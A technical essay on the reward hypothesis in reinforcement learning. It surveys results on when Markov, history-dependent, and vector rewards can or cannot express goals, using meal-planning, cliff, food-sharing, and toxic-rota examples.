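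Let $x_F$ and $x_P$ be the rewards for fish and pasta at lunch, and $y_F$ and $y_P$ the rewards at dinner. Each day starts with lunch, and a day's rewards count for $\gamma^2$ as much as those of the day before. The policy "fish then pasta" therefore has the value

$$v_{FP} = \frac{x_F + \gamma y_P}{1 - \gamma^2}$$

and the other three have the same form. Adding the values of the two acceptable policies gives

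$$v_{FP} + v_{PF} = \frac{x_F + x_P + \gamma (y_F + y_P)}{1 - \gamma^2} = v_{FF} + v_{PP}$$

The two acceptable policies together always earn the same total reward as the two unacceptable ones, because each pair serves each dish once at each meal. If both acceptable policies were better than both unacceptable ones, the acceptable pair's total would be larger. So no choice of the four rewards works, even under the looser version of the definition.

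For example, let $\gamma = 0.9$, and let the designer pay 1 for fish at lunch, 1 for pasta at dinner and 0 otherwise:

| Lunch | Dinner | Acceptable? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | Pasta | Yes | 10 |
| Fish | Fish | No | 5.26 |
| Pasta | Pasta | No | 4.74 |
| Pasta | Fish | Yes | 0 |

This reward ranks one acceptable policy highest and the other lowest. An agent that maximised it would still give the person a varied diet, even though the reward doesn't express the whole task. But if the agent couldn't get pasta for dinner, it would serve fish at both meals, when it should have switched to pasta at lunch.

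Abel and colleagues use an abstract version of this example and show that changing the discount or the transitions between states doesn't help. They also give a more familiar example, the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid, where the state is the agent's position. Skalse and Abate give a general rule that explains both cases. A set of policies is the full set of optimal policies for some Markov reward only if it consists of every policy that chooses from a fixed list of allowed actions in each state. The meal planner's lists must allow both fish and pasta at each meal, so the optimal policies also include fish at both meals.

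Adding memory to the state removes the obstacle. Suppose the state includes the last dish served as well as the current meal, and the reward is 1 for a dish that differs from the last one and 0 for a repeat or for the very first meal. Alternating now has a value of $0.9/(1 - 0.9) = 9$ whichever dish comes first, and any repeat lowers it. The reward is still Markov because it depends only on the latest step, but the state now records the previous dish. The agent also needs this memory, because otherwise it can't know which dish to serve next.

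Abel and colleagues' other counterexample is less troubling. Alice accepts one policy and rejects another that differs from it only in a state the agent can never reach. The two policies produce the same behaviour, so every reward gives them the same value. Arguably, Alice has no goal in this case for a reward to express.

### Finding a reward when one exists

Abel and colleagues also provide an algorithm that takes an environment and a task and either finds a suitable reward or establishes that there isn't one. It relies on the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards. Let $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. From the starting state $s_0$,

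$$v_\pi(s_0) = \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

The weights depend only on the policy and the environment, so the algorithm can compute them before anyone has chosen a reward. The requirement that policy 1 score higher than policy 2 then becomes a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Linear programming, a standard method for optimising under such inequalities, can solve the whole set at once.

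Given a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm looks for a reward that gives them all the same value and makes that value exceed their neighbours' values by the largest possible margin. A neighbour is an unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state. Comparing neighbours is enough because any suboptimal policy can be made optimal by changing one state's action at a time, without ever lowering the policy's value. Starting from an unacceptable policy, these changes must pass through a neighbour before reaching an acceptable policy, so if every neighbour is worse than the acceptable policies, the starting policy is too. In the meal example, the neighbours are fish twice and pasta twice. The largest possible margin is zero, so the algorithm reports that no suitable reward exists.

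This saves a lot of work. An environment with four states and three actions has 81 deterministic policies, but only eight of them differ from any given policy in exactly one state. The running time grows polynomially with the size of the environment and the list of acceptable policies, although that list can be very long. Polynomial running time also requires that rewards can take any value. If the designer allows only a few values, such as 0 and 1, deciding whether a reward can satisfy a given list of policy comparisons is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

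Abel and colleagues used the algorithm to estimate how common inexpressible tasks are. For each setting they sampled 200 random sets of acceptable policies, usually with two policies per set, in an environment that normally had four states, three actions, random transitions and a discount of 0.95. In nearly every setting, no reward could express some of the tasks. The expressible share fell as the sets grew larger and as the policies within a set became less alike. The looser definition made more tasks expressible. So the meal planner isn't an isolated case. But people don't choose tasks by picking policies at random, so the experiment doesn't estimate how many of the tasks people want are inexpressible.

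In a second experiment, the agent had to cross a small grid with a goal and a fire, and slipped sideways on 35% of its moves. Alice accepted two extremely cautious policies. Under both, an agent next to the fire chooses a move that can't lead into it and waits for a slip to carry it onwards. Abel and colleagues trained agents with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action. Over 50 runs, agents with the computed reward quickly learned an acceptable policy. Agents with the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire learned policies that were, on average, slightly different from the acceptable ones, because that reward favours less cautious routes. Faster learning is to be expected with the computed reward, since it contains much more information about the wanted behaviour.

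Alice also has to know where Bob will be working. Suppose two buildings each have two rooms. In the first building, action 1 keeps the agent in its room and action 2 moves it to the other. In the second, the effects are reversed. Alice wants action 1 in room 1 and action 2 in room 2, which means ending up in room 1 in the first building and room 2 in the second. If the reward depends only on the room, each building has a suitable reward, but no single reward works in both. Rewarding the right action in each room would solve this case, but Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for rewards that depend on actions.

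### Goals as preferences over histories

Defining tasks as sets or rankings of policies oddly requires Alice to specify behaviour before Bob has worked out how to behave. Bowling and colleagues argue that this leaves too small a role for intelligence. They instead define a goal as a preference over distributions on finite histories, without reference to any environment. The environment determines which histories are possible, and the agent has to find out how to produce the good ones. One policy is at least as good as another if its distribution over histories is at least as good at every history length from some point onwards.

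They start from four axioms that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proposed in the 1940s. Here $A \succsim B$ means that $A$ is at least as good as $B$, and $pA + (1-p)C$ is a gamble that gives $A$ with probability $p$ and $C$ otherwise.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | For any $A$ and $B$, either $A \succsim B$ or $B \succsim A$, or both |
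| Transitivity | If $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$ |
| Independence | $A \succsim B$ exactly when $pA + (1-p)C \succsim pB + (1-p)C$, for every $C$ and every $p$ between 0 and 1 |
| Continuity | If $A \succsim B \succsim C$, some $p$ makes $pA + (1-p)C$ exactly as good as $B$ |

Completeness means that, given any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Independence means that someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefers a coin flip between tea and juice to a coin flip between coffee and juice. Continuity rules out absolute priorities. If $A$ is a small prize, $B$ is nothing and $C$ is a fatal accident, there must be some chance of the accident at which a gamble between $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$.

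Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when there is a utility function $u$ whose expected value ranks the distributions in the same order. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) restates this result and notes that $u$ is unique up to adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number.

The four axioms are enough for a version of the reward hypothesis. Let $h$ be the history so far and $t$ the next step, consisting of an observation and an action. The reward for that step can be the change in utility:

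$$r(t; h) = u(h \text{ followed by } t) - u(h)$$

These rewards add up to the utility of the final history minus that of the empty one, because the intermediate terms cancel. Maximising expected total reward is therefore the same as maximising expected utility. For the meal planner, $u$ could be the number of times the dish has changed, which gives a reward of 1 for each change and 0 for each repeat.

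The drawback is that this reward may depend on everything that has ever happened. Bowling and colleagues warn that computing it could require more memory than any real agent or observer has. To get a Markov reward, they add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. It requires that putting the same step $t$ in front of two futures multiplies the difference between them by a fixed factor $\gamma(t)$, from 0 to 1, whatever the futures are. In terms of utility:

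$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$$

where $t \cdot A$ means $t$ followed by $A$. Since an axiom about preferences shouldn't assume a utility function, Bowling and colleagues rearrange this equation into a comparison of two gambles:

$$p\,(t \cdot A) + (1-p)\,B \;\sim\; p\,(t \cdot B) + (1-p)\,A, \qquad \text{where } p = \frac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}$$

The symbol $\sim$ means "exactly as good as". When $\gamma(t) = 1$, each side is a coin flip. One side gives either $t$ followed by $A$, or $B$ alone, and the other gives either $t$ followed by $B$, or $A$ alone. The agent then doesn't care which of the two futures $t$ delays.

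The Markov Reward Theorem says that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there are a Markov reward $r(t)$ and a discount $\gamma(t)$ such that

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

and the expected value of $u$ ranks every distribution correctly. Most of the proof takes one step. Give the empty history a utility of 0 and put it in place of $B$ in the equation for utility differences. Then $u(t \cdot A)$ equals $u(t)$ plus $\gamma(t)u(A)$, and $u(t)$ is the reward.

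The meal planner breaks the fifth axiom. Let $A$ be pasta at dinner and $B$ be fish at dinner. After fish at lunch, $A$ is better, so $u(A) - u(B)$ must be positive, but after pasta at lunch, $B$ is better, so the same difference must be negative. No discount can satisfy both if a step contains only the current meal and dish. If the observation also includes the last dish, "pasta after fish" and "pasta after pasta" are different steps and can have different rewards.

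Bowling and colleagues show that the reward hypothesis holds for a goal if its preferences satisfy the axioms, so someone who rejects the hypothesis should be able to say which axiom their goal violates. But the theorem lets the discount vary from step to step, while the usual formulation keeps it fixed.

### Discounts that vary

*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) gives an example of seemingly rational preferences that a reward with a fixed discount can't express. An agent walks along the side of a cliff forever. Staying on the low path is worth 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. The agent can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Pitis assigns utilities to several plans that mix walking and jumping, and proves that no reward with a fixed discount fits them all if the only states are the three paths. With a discount of 0.9,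 rewards that are right for the best plans give the high path a value of −30 and the middle path −20, although the high path should be worth more.

Pitis adds three axioms to the usual four and derives a reward and a multiplier for each pair of state and action. The multiplier can even exceed 1, as long as the distant future eventually fades. A designer who insists on a fixed discount can still find a reward that gives the optimal policy the right value. If $U^*(s,a)$ is the utility of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and $U^*(s')$ is the utility of acting optimally from the next state, that reward is

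$$R(s,a) = U^*(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[U^*(s')]$$

A fixed discount therefore does no harm if the agent finds the best policy, but an agent that doesn't may choose the worse of two flawed policies, as in the cliff example. Calculating this reward also requires knowing the utility of optimal behaviour, which is most of what the agent has to learn.

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) gets a similar result from a simpler axiom, memorylessness, which requires that what has already happened not affect how the agent ranks its possible futures from the current state. This gives each step a reward and a positive multiplier on everything that follows, so two numbers per step replace one number for every possible trajectory. A stronger axiom, additivity, fixes the multiplier at 1 and gives a plain sum of rewards. Bowling and colleagues prove that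 their fifth axiom is equivalent to memorylessness if $\gamma(t)$ can exceed 1, and to additivity if $\gamma(t)$ is always 1.

### Risk and the ability to go back

Many people would take a guaranteed 5 over a coin flip between 11 and nothing, even though the coin flip averages 5.5. Economists often model this caution with a concave utility function, which rises more slowly as the total grows. If utility is the square root of the total, the guaranteed 5 has a utility of 2.24, while the coin flip has an expected utility of 1.66.

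Skalse and Abate asked whether a designer can replace an ordinary Markov reward with a cautious one whose returns are a nonlinear rescaling of the original's. They proved that this is impossible when the discount is at least 0.5, as it almost always is in practice. If two Markov rewards rank every possible infinite trajectory in the same order, their returns can differ only by a constant and a positive multiple, which rules out nonlinear rescaling. This is because an agent that switches between two moves can split the total discounted weight between them in any proportion, so the ranking of all such sequences determines how much each reward is worth compared with the others.

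Memory helps here too. Without discounting, the state can include the total received so far, and each reward can be the increase in the square root of that total. A gain of 5 then brings a reward of 2.24 to an agent with nothing and 1 to an agent that already has 4. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their theorem has an exception, which works in much the same way. In a tree-shaped environment, where every state can be reached by only one route, a designer can transform the return in any way. They don't think this overcomes the limits of Markov rewards, since the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment and the resulting reward wouldn't carry over to another one.

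Some forms of caution can't be expressed by any reward, even one that depends on the agent's whole history. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1 itself. If its score is the average total minus a large penalty for variance, it does best to choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. They note that adding the first reward to the state makes this behaviour expressible. But a variance penalty also violates independence. Suppose the penalty is ten times the variance. A certain 1 scores 1 and a certain 0 scores 0, but a coin flip between them scores $0.5 - 2.5 = -2$. Independence requires the coin flip to be better than the certain 0. No reward can reproduce this whole ranking, because the expected value of a gamble always lies between the values of its outcomes.

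Skalse and Abate also describe what they call modal tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. For example, a cleaning robot told "you should always be able to return to the start" must avoid rooms it can't get out of, even if it has no plans to go back. If the designer knows that the cellar door in one house locks from the outside, they can penalise entering the cellar, but the same penalty might be pointless in another house. Skalse and Abate prove that an ordinary reward can express any modal task in each particular environment, but that no ordinary reward can express it in all environments, unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible.

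Remembering the past doesn't help, because the robot could have exactly the same history in a house where the cellar door locks and in one where it doesn't. Pitis raises a related problem about comparing trajectories. A run in which the agent risked entering a dangerous region but happened not to may look as good as a safe one.

Skalse and Abate suggest letting the agent learn a second value function that estimates how well it could return to the start from each state. The main reward would shrink towards zero wherever returning was impossible. They sketch the algorithm but don't test it. If it works, the agent will still learn from a number at each step, but the number will depend on what the agent has learned about its environment, so the designer won't have to list the dangerous rooms.

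### Automata and logic as memory

A designer who wants a reward to depend on the past must specify which parts of the past matter. One option is a reward machine, a small automaton whose state changes as relevant events happen and determines the reward. Suppose an agent in the five-cell corridor has to visit both ends. The machine needs four states: neither end visited, only cell 1 visited, only cell 5 visited, and both visited. It gives a reward of 1 on entering the last state. An agent that observes both its cell and the machine's state can determine which way to go from cell 3, and it has at most 20 combinations to learn about instead of an unlimited number of histories.

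Linear temporal logic (LTL) instead describes what should happen over time, using formulas built from operators such as "eventually", "always" and "until". The corridor task becomes "eventually cell 1 and eventually cell 5". *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines the objective as $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\xi[\varphi(\xi)]$, where $\varphi(\xi)$ is 1 if the trajectory $\xi$ satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't. A policy's score is therefore its probability of satisfying the formula. Such a formula resembles a stated goal because it describes an outcome without specifying how to reward progress towards it.

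*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) compares reward machines with linear temporal logic (LTL). Reward machines can distinguish the same patterns of events as regular expressions, which programmers use to search text, but unlike LTL, they can't express conditions on infinite sequences. "Keep visiting both ends forever" is an example, because no finite part of a run can show whether the agent will satisfy it. A reward machine can reward each round trip, which will often produce the right behaviour, but with a fixed discount an early round trip counts for more than a late one. The LTL formula isn't satisfied if the agent eventually stops, no matter how many trips it made before then.

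Abel and Ho treat all these formalisms as languages for goals. Since a reward is, for them, only notation for preferences, one can ask of any such language which preferences it can express and how easy it is to compute with. Their survey of goal languages includes these:

| Goal language | What it evaluates | Expressivity according to Abel and Ho |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | Expected discounted total | The baseline |
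| Distributional | The full distribution of returns | Same as Markov reward |
| First-order logic | Whether a state meets a condition | Same as Markov reward |
| Average reward | Long-run reward per step | Greater |
| Risk-sensitive | Returns, allowing for risk | Greater |
| Satisficing | Whether the result is good enough | Greater |
| Temporal logic | Whether events satisfy a formula over time | Greater |
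| Reward programs | Whatever a program computes from events | Greater |

A language described as more expressive than Markov rewards can't always express everything they can. For example, average reward can't express a preference for reaching a good situation in ten steps rather than ten thousand, because a finite delay has no effect on the long-run average. A discounted Markov reward can, so the choice between them depends partly on the goal.

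Different reward functions can also express the same goal. Abel and Ho cite a 1999 result by Andrew Ng and colleagues about shaping, which means adding intermediate rewards to speed up learning. If a designer attaches a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to each reward, the intermediate values of $\Phi$ cancel over a run. Every policy from the same start therefore gains or loses the same amount, and the optimal policy stays the same. A marathon runner who earns a bonus for each improvement on the previous day's time, with no penalty for getting slower, has a different goal, because the runner can earn more by repeatedly slowing down and improving again. A matching penalty for getting slower would remove that incentive.

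### What memory cannot repair

Pitis describes a general way to build the missing memory into the state. Two histories that end in the same original state count as one new state if the agent would rank all its possible future policies the same way after either of them, and as separate new states otherwise. The agent's preferences then depend only on its current state. However, the number of new states can be infinite even when the original environment is finite.

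The failure in the meal example can therefore fairly be blamed on the chosen state, but a better state can have drawbacks of its own, which is one reason Abel and colleagues give for studying Markov rewards. After 30 meals with a choice of two dishes, there are more than a billion possible histories, and an agent that treats each one as new can't learn from experience. Remembering only the last dish avoids this problem, but someone has to know that nothing else matters, so choosing the state is part of specifying the goal.

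Other limits come from maximizing a single expected total. Skalse and Abate give the example of a policy that plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. No Markov reward makes this the only optimal policy, and a longer memory doesn't change that, because a mixture can't have a higher expected value than the best of the policies it mixes. In an actual game, randomness can help because an opponent may learn to exploit any pattern. But a designer who wants randomness for its own sake, perhaps to share out a benefit fairly, has a preference that violates the independence axiom.

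Psychologists have found many cases in which people's choices violate the axioms. Bowling and colleagues answer that people's behaviour is separate from their goals, since someone can pursue a coherent goal badly. This defence is reasonable when a person would correct the choice after thinking it over, but weaker when they would still reject the axiom. The philosopher Ruth Chang, cited by both Bowling and colleagues and Abel and Ho, argues that some values, such as justice and mercy, can't be compared. Someone who agrees with Chang may refuse to rank two outcomes without being indifferent between them. A reward can't express that refusal, because for any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal.

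## One reward or several

A designer usually wants several things from an agent, such as speed, safety and low cost, and a scalar reward has to combine them into one number. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), by Peter Vamplew, Benjamin Smith and ten colleagues, is the main direct reply to the 2021 paper and argues that a scalar reward often can't do this. Vamplew and his colleagues accept that maximising reward can produce intelligence but deny that the reward can be a scalar. They want the agent to receive a vector, with one number for each objective, and to have a utility function that scores how good any such vector is for the user.

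Silver and colleagues wrote that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and that multi-objective methods solve only special cases. Vamplew and colleagues answer that the scalar is the special case, since it is a vector with one entry. In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley recall that Sutton put the opposite view more bluntly after their 2015 talk, telling them "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

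### Sharing food between two people

Suppose a robot feeds Ana and Ben and has three options. It can give Ana ten portions and Ben none, give Ben ten and Ana none, or divide the food, which wastes some and leaves each person with four. The payoffs are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4).

A weighted sum gives Ana's portions a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and Ben's a weight of $1 - w$. The three options then score $10w$, $10(1-w)$ and 4. Either $w$ or $1 - w$ is at least 0.5, so one of the lopsided options always scores at least 5, and no choice of weights makes the robot share. The rule "maximise the worse of the two payoffs" makes it share, because it scores the options 0, 0 and 4.

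The best trade-offs between two objectives form a frontier. Vamplew and colleagues mention, as a well-known limit, that weighted sums can't find the trade-offs where the frontier curves inward. Skalse and Abate proved that, when policies are ranked by several expected returns, a Markov reward can reproduce the whole ranking only if some weighted sum of the original rewards also does. A Markov reward therefore can't reproduce the ranking given by "maximise the worse" unless one of the returns is never higher than the others, in which case only that return matters.

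The rule is also ambiguous when chance is involved. If the robot flips a coin between (10, 0) and (0, 10), each person gets five portions on average. Applying the rule to these averages gives 5, which beats sharing. But every flip leaves someone with nothing, so applying the rule to each outcome and then averaging gives 0.

| Option | Average payoffs | Rule applied to the averages | Average of the rule's results |
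|---|---|---|---|
| All to Ana | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| All to Ben | (0, 10) | 0 | 0 |
| Share | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| Flip a coin | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |

If $\mathbf{G}$ is the vector of returns from one run and $u$ is the utility function, the two columns are $u(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}])$, the scalarised expected return, and $\mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{G})]$, the expected scalarised return. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) recommends averaging first when the same user runs a policy many times and the returns build up. The coin is better for both Ana and Ben in the long run if they can store food, but not if there is only one meal. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) says averaging first is more common in the field, while game theorists usually score first.

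A utility function can also apply at every step. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that hits things. The risk of injury rises steeply with the force of an impact, and many gentle bumps don't add up to one violent crash. All three procedures agree if the utility function is a weighted sum. Otherwise they can favour different policies, and one problem may need more than one procedure.

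Mertens and colleagues' main example is a monthly rota for three workers and three toxic tasks. The most skilled worker gets a dose of about 17.5 from a day on the worst task, and the next most skilled gets 28. Harm from a single day rises sharply at around 25, so if only daily harm mattered, the most skilled worker should always do that task. But 30 such days add up to 525, and harm from a month's exposure rises sharply at around 400. The employer therefore has to compromise between daily and monthly harm, and they add a further limit on each worker's average exposure over many months.

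### What a single reward can absorb

Defenders of scalar reward might reply that a designer can build the trade-off into the reward. This works for Ana and Ben's single meal if the robot gets a reward of 4 for sharing and 0 for either lopsided option. It also works for any rule that applies to each step separately, as Mertens and colleagues acknowledge. Weighted sums of the original payoffs fail in the food example, but a designer who knows the right rule doesn't have to use one.

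If the portions arrive one at a time, the reward has to depend on what each person already has, so supporters of a scalar reward can add running totals to the state. Suppose Ana has three portions and Ben has one. Giving Ben another raises the smaller total from 1 to 2 and earns a reward of 1, while giving it to Ana earns nothing. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the smaller final total, so the robot maximises the average of the rule's results. Totals for each day and month would likewise cover the first two limits on the toxic rota.

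Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley object that such an agent would learn slowly because it would get no reward until the end of a run, when the final totals are known. The designer can avoid this delay by rewarding each change in the score as it happens. They argue more convincingly that if the agent has to observe the separate totals anyway, it seems wasteful to train it only on a number computed from them. But this argument is about efficiency, and they acknowledge that slow learning doesn't contradict the reward-is-enough hypothesis.

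Running totals within each run don't help when the rule applies to averages over runs. Under that rule, giving everything to Ana and giving everything to Ben are equally good because both score 0. The independence axiom requires them to remain equally good when each is replaced by a coin flip between that option and giving everything to Ben. But the first replacement is a coin flip between Ana and Ben, which scores 5, while the second still gives everything to Ben and scores 0. No reward can make a coin flip better than both of its outcomes, so the scalar reply fails in this case.

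Making the runs longer partly solves this problem. If a run lasts 1,000 days and the state records the totals for the whole period, a robot rewarded for the smaller total will alternate between Ana and Ben. Each gets 5,000 portions, compared with 4,000 from sharing every day. This seems right when food really does accumulate, because the problem in that case was ending the run too early. It is harder to do with a large fleet of machines working in parallel, because each would need access to the totals of all the others.

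In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), including "Reward Is Enough" co-author Satinder Singh, show that no fixed reward can express goals that depend in a curved way on how often the agent takes each action in each state. They turn the problem into a game in which one player chooses the policy and an opponent keeps changing the reward. In the food example, the opponent would raise the weight on whichever person was behind. The robot would still maximise one number at any moment, but the weights used to calculate it would change from week to week.

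Defenders of scalar reward can also point out that an agent must choose one action, so something has to settle the conflict. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley agree, and their agent turns vectors into scalars internally before it acts. But this doesn't show that the reward has to arrive as a scalar. An agent that receives the separate numbers can later change how it combines them. Choosing also doesn't always require a single score, since an agent can compare its options on safety and use speed only to break ties.

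### When safety comes strictly first

That tie-breaking procedure is a lexicographic ordering, named after the way a dictionary orders words by their first letter, then their second, and so on. Vamplew and colleagues correctly cite it as an example of a utility that no scalar can represent. It violates the continuity axiom, because no extra chance of a fatal accident is small enough to be worth a faster trip.

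*Beyond Scalar Rewards* explains that only this axiom of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms must be dropped. The mathematician Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences satisfying the other three always have a utility, though it may be a vector whose entries are compared in order of priority. The paper extends this to sequences of events and shows that a single infinitely bad outcome leads to a vector with two entries, one for safety and one for everything else.

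A large penalty often approximates strict priority well enough. Suppose an accident reduces the reward by 1,000,000 and everything else about a trip adds between 0 and 100. The agent then behaves as if safety came strictly first whenever its options differ in accident risk by more than one in 10,000. When the difference is smaller, it starts to trade safety for speed. Most people would probably want it to, because a taxi that put safety strictly first would never drive if driving added any risk at all. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* mentions earlier work that softens strict priority by allowing each objective some slack.

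### What extra rewards can express

Several rewards can express some tasks that a single Markov reward cannot, such as the meal planner's task of making lunch and dinner differ. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, solves an abstract version of this task with two rewards and a minimum return for each. In terms of meals, the first reward is 1 for every pasta dish and the second is −1. The minimum returns are 2 and −8, so the discounted number of pasta dishes must lie between 2 and 8. With a discount of 0.9, that number is 0 for a planner that always serves fish, 10 for one that always serves pasta, and 4.74 or 5.26 for one that alternates, depending on which dish comes first. Only the alternating planners meet both minimums.

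Miura proved that enough rewards, each with a minimum return, can pick out any set of acceptable deterministic policies, provided that no acceptable policy takes the same actions in the same states, equally often, as an unacceptable one. This never requires more rewards than there are unacceptable policies. A single reward with a single minimum works only if no mixture of acceptable policies has the same expected pattern of actions as a mixture of unacceptable ones. The meal task fails this test because an equal mixture of the two alternating planners has the same pattern as an equal mixture of the two repetitive ones.

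So vectors do express more, but in the meal example this is because of how the planner uses them. The two rewards measure the same thing with opposite signs, and the example works because their minimum returns set both a floor and a ceiling. The solution also accepts a planner that flips a coin at every meal. That planner repeats a dish half the time, but its expected discounted number of pasta dishes is exactly 5, so it meets both limits. No other rewards and minimum returns would exclude it while keeping both alternating planners, because its expected pattern of actions is an even mixture of theirs. Remembering the last dish solves the problem without this gap.

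*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* likewise notes that Miura's rewards are not universally expressive. Bowling and colleagues add that the extra expressivity always means giving up at least one axiom. Miura thinks that axiom is independence.

Given results like these, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, would keep using reward as long as designers know what they give up by writing down a reward function. For example, the completeness axiom requires a designer to compare a walk on the beach with breakfast on a single scale. They also want researchers to stay open to other ways of expressing goals, such as constraints and logic. The reward hypothesis is one of their three dogmas. They would abandon the other two, which are the field's focus on environments at the expense of agents and its habit of treating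 learning as a search that stops once it finds a solution.

Vector rewards are only a limited help with values that can't be compared. Without a utility function, (10, 0) and (0, 10) can remain unranked, since each is better for a different person. But a utility function that scores every vector ranks every pair of outcomes, just as a scalar reward does.

### Drives, setpoints and dopamine

Vamplew and colleagues think that animals already use several rewards. Evolution selects for reproduction, but an animal need not represent reproduction as a goal. It has hunger, thirst, pain, sexual desire and social attachment, and even salt intake involves separate signals from taste, digestion and the blood. They argue that brain regions that seem to put different goods into a common currency don't show that animals have a single reward, because the relative values of those goods keep changing, as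 when hunger makes food worth more.

However, one reward can easily reproduce a changing exchange rate if the state includes the animal's condition. Suppose an animal is 2 units too cold and 3 units short of water. Its discomfort is the sum of the squares, 4 + 9 = 13, and its reward is the reduction in discomfort. One unit of water lowers discomfort to 8, for a reward of 5, while one unit of warmth earns only 3. After the animal drinks two units of water, a third earns only 1, while a unit of warmth still earns 3.

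Hamidi and Deacon (2025, revised 2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, criticise scalar reward but concede that having many drives isn't enough to defeat it, because a fixed function can combine the drives and the state can account for context. They think the real difficulty is that variables such as body temperature and salt have lethal limits, so a drive is a minimum condition to meet rather than a quantity to maximise. For example, an animal might need to gather food while keeping its average risk of death to at most 1%. If foraging carries a 2% risk and hiding carries none, the best policy is to forage half the time, a mixture that scalar reward never requires.

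Bowling and colleagues had already shown that goals with constraints of this kind can violate independence and continuity, so the mathematics is sound. The application to biology is less certain, since the violation depends on the limit applying to average risk. If the limit instead applies to what happens to one animal, an ordinary reward can account for it, because an animal that freezes to death collects no more food. Hamidi and Deacon also argue that completeness fails because nobody can rank grass against grasshoppers. That may be true of evolution's products, but it has little bearing on whether a particular grasshopper's preferences are complete.

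They also cite some experimental evidence. Lee and colleagues (2024) found that individual dopamine neurons signal errors in predicting different features, rather than sending the same number. Weber and colleagues (2025) reported several independent reward pathways from the body that feed into the dopamine system. Dulberg and colleagues (2022 and 2023) built agents from several competing "selves", each with its own objective, and these did better than single-reward agents in complex, changing environments. These results are good evidence that separate signals help a brain or a program learn, but weaker evidence about goals, because a learner could split one overall reward into parts just to make it easier to predict.

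The argument from timescales has a similar weakness. Vamplew and colleagues say that pain and hunger can't share a reward signal because pain needs an immediate response and hunger can wait for hours or days. But a burning hand gets worse much faster than an empty stomach, so an agent with one reward would also deal with the hand first. A real difficulty arises if the animal discounts the two at different rates. With discount factors of 0.5 per step for pain and 0.9 for hunger, the two count equally now, but ten steps ahead hunger counts about 357 times as much as pain. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) shows that a single reward can still combine them, but it has to depend on more than the latest step, for instance on how much time has passed.

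### One signal for every part of a brain

Byrnes raises a different problem, about what a reward trains. A young songbird has to learn to sing and also decide how much time to spend practising instead of looking for food. If better singing brings more reward, a bird that sings badly finds practice unrewarding and stops just when it needs practice most. If worse singing brings more reward, the bird practises but learns to sing badly. Rewarding improvement doesn't work either, because a bird that improves very slowly should still keep going. A reward for wanting to be a good singer would be right, but would require a concept most birds probably don't have.

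According to Byrnes, evolution's solution is to use both signals, the first to train the part of the brain that controls the song and the second to train the part that chooses activities. Because each signal trains its own part, the two don't have to be combined the way the entries of a vector reward do.

In principle, one reward for singing well as an adult could express the bird's goal, and a perfect learner could learn from it alone by working out that practice would improve its singing months later. But the birdsong case shows that a brain with limited foresight can learn much better from separate signals. That is a serious objection to using one reward to train everything, and it is consistent with Sutton's remark that reward is enough for the problem but not for the solution. Byrnes would apply the same idea to an artificial agent that designs solar panels and reports to people on its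 work. He would train the part that chooses its words for honesty alone, so that it has no incentive to mislead people in order to get a better panel.

### Revising the trade-off later

Vamplew and colleagues' most practical argument applies even when a scalar can express the goal. Suppose a self-driving car can take a motorway, which needs 30 minutes and 5 litres of fuel, or a back road, which needs 40 minutes and 3 litres. If a minute costs the passenger 0.20 and a litre costs 0.80, the motorway costs 10 in total and the back road 10.40. When fuel rises to 1.50 a litre, the totals become 13.50 and 12.50, so the car should switch to the back road. A car that has learned the minutes and litres separately can recalculate the totals immediately, but one that has learned only the original totals has to learn again from the new reward.

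This is the idea behind multi-policy learning. The agent learns a set of policies in advance, each best for a different trade-off, and a person or a utility function picks one. A weighted sum is enough for the car at any given fuel price, so the benefit comes entirely from keeping the parts separate. The agent must still have received a signal for everything that may matter later, so changing the weights won't make the car quieter if nobody measured noise.

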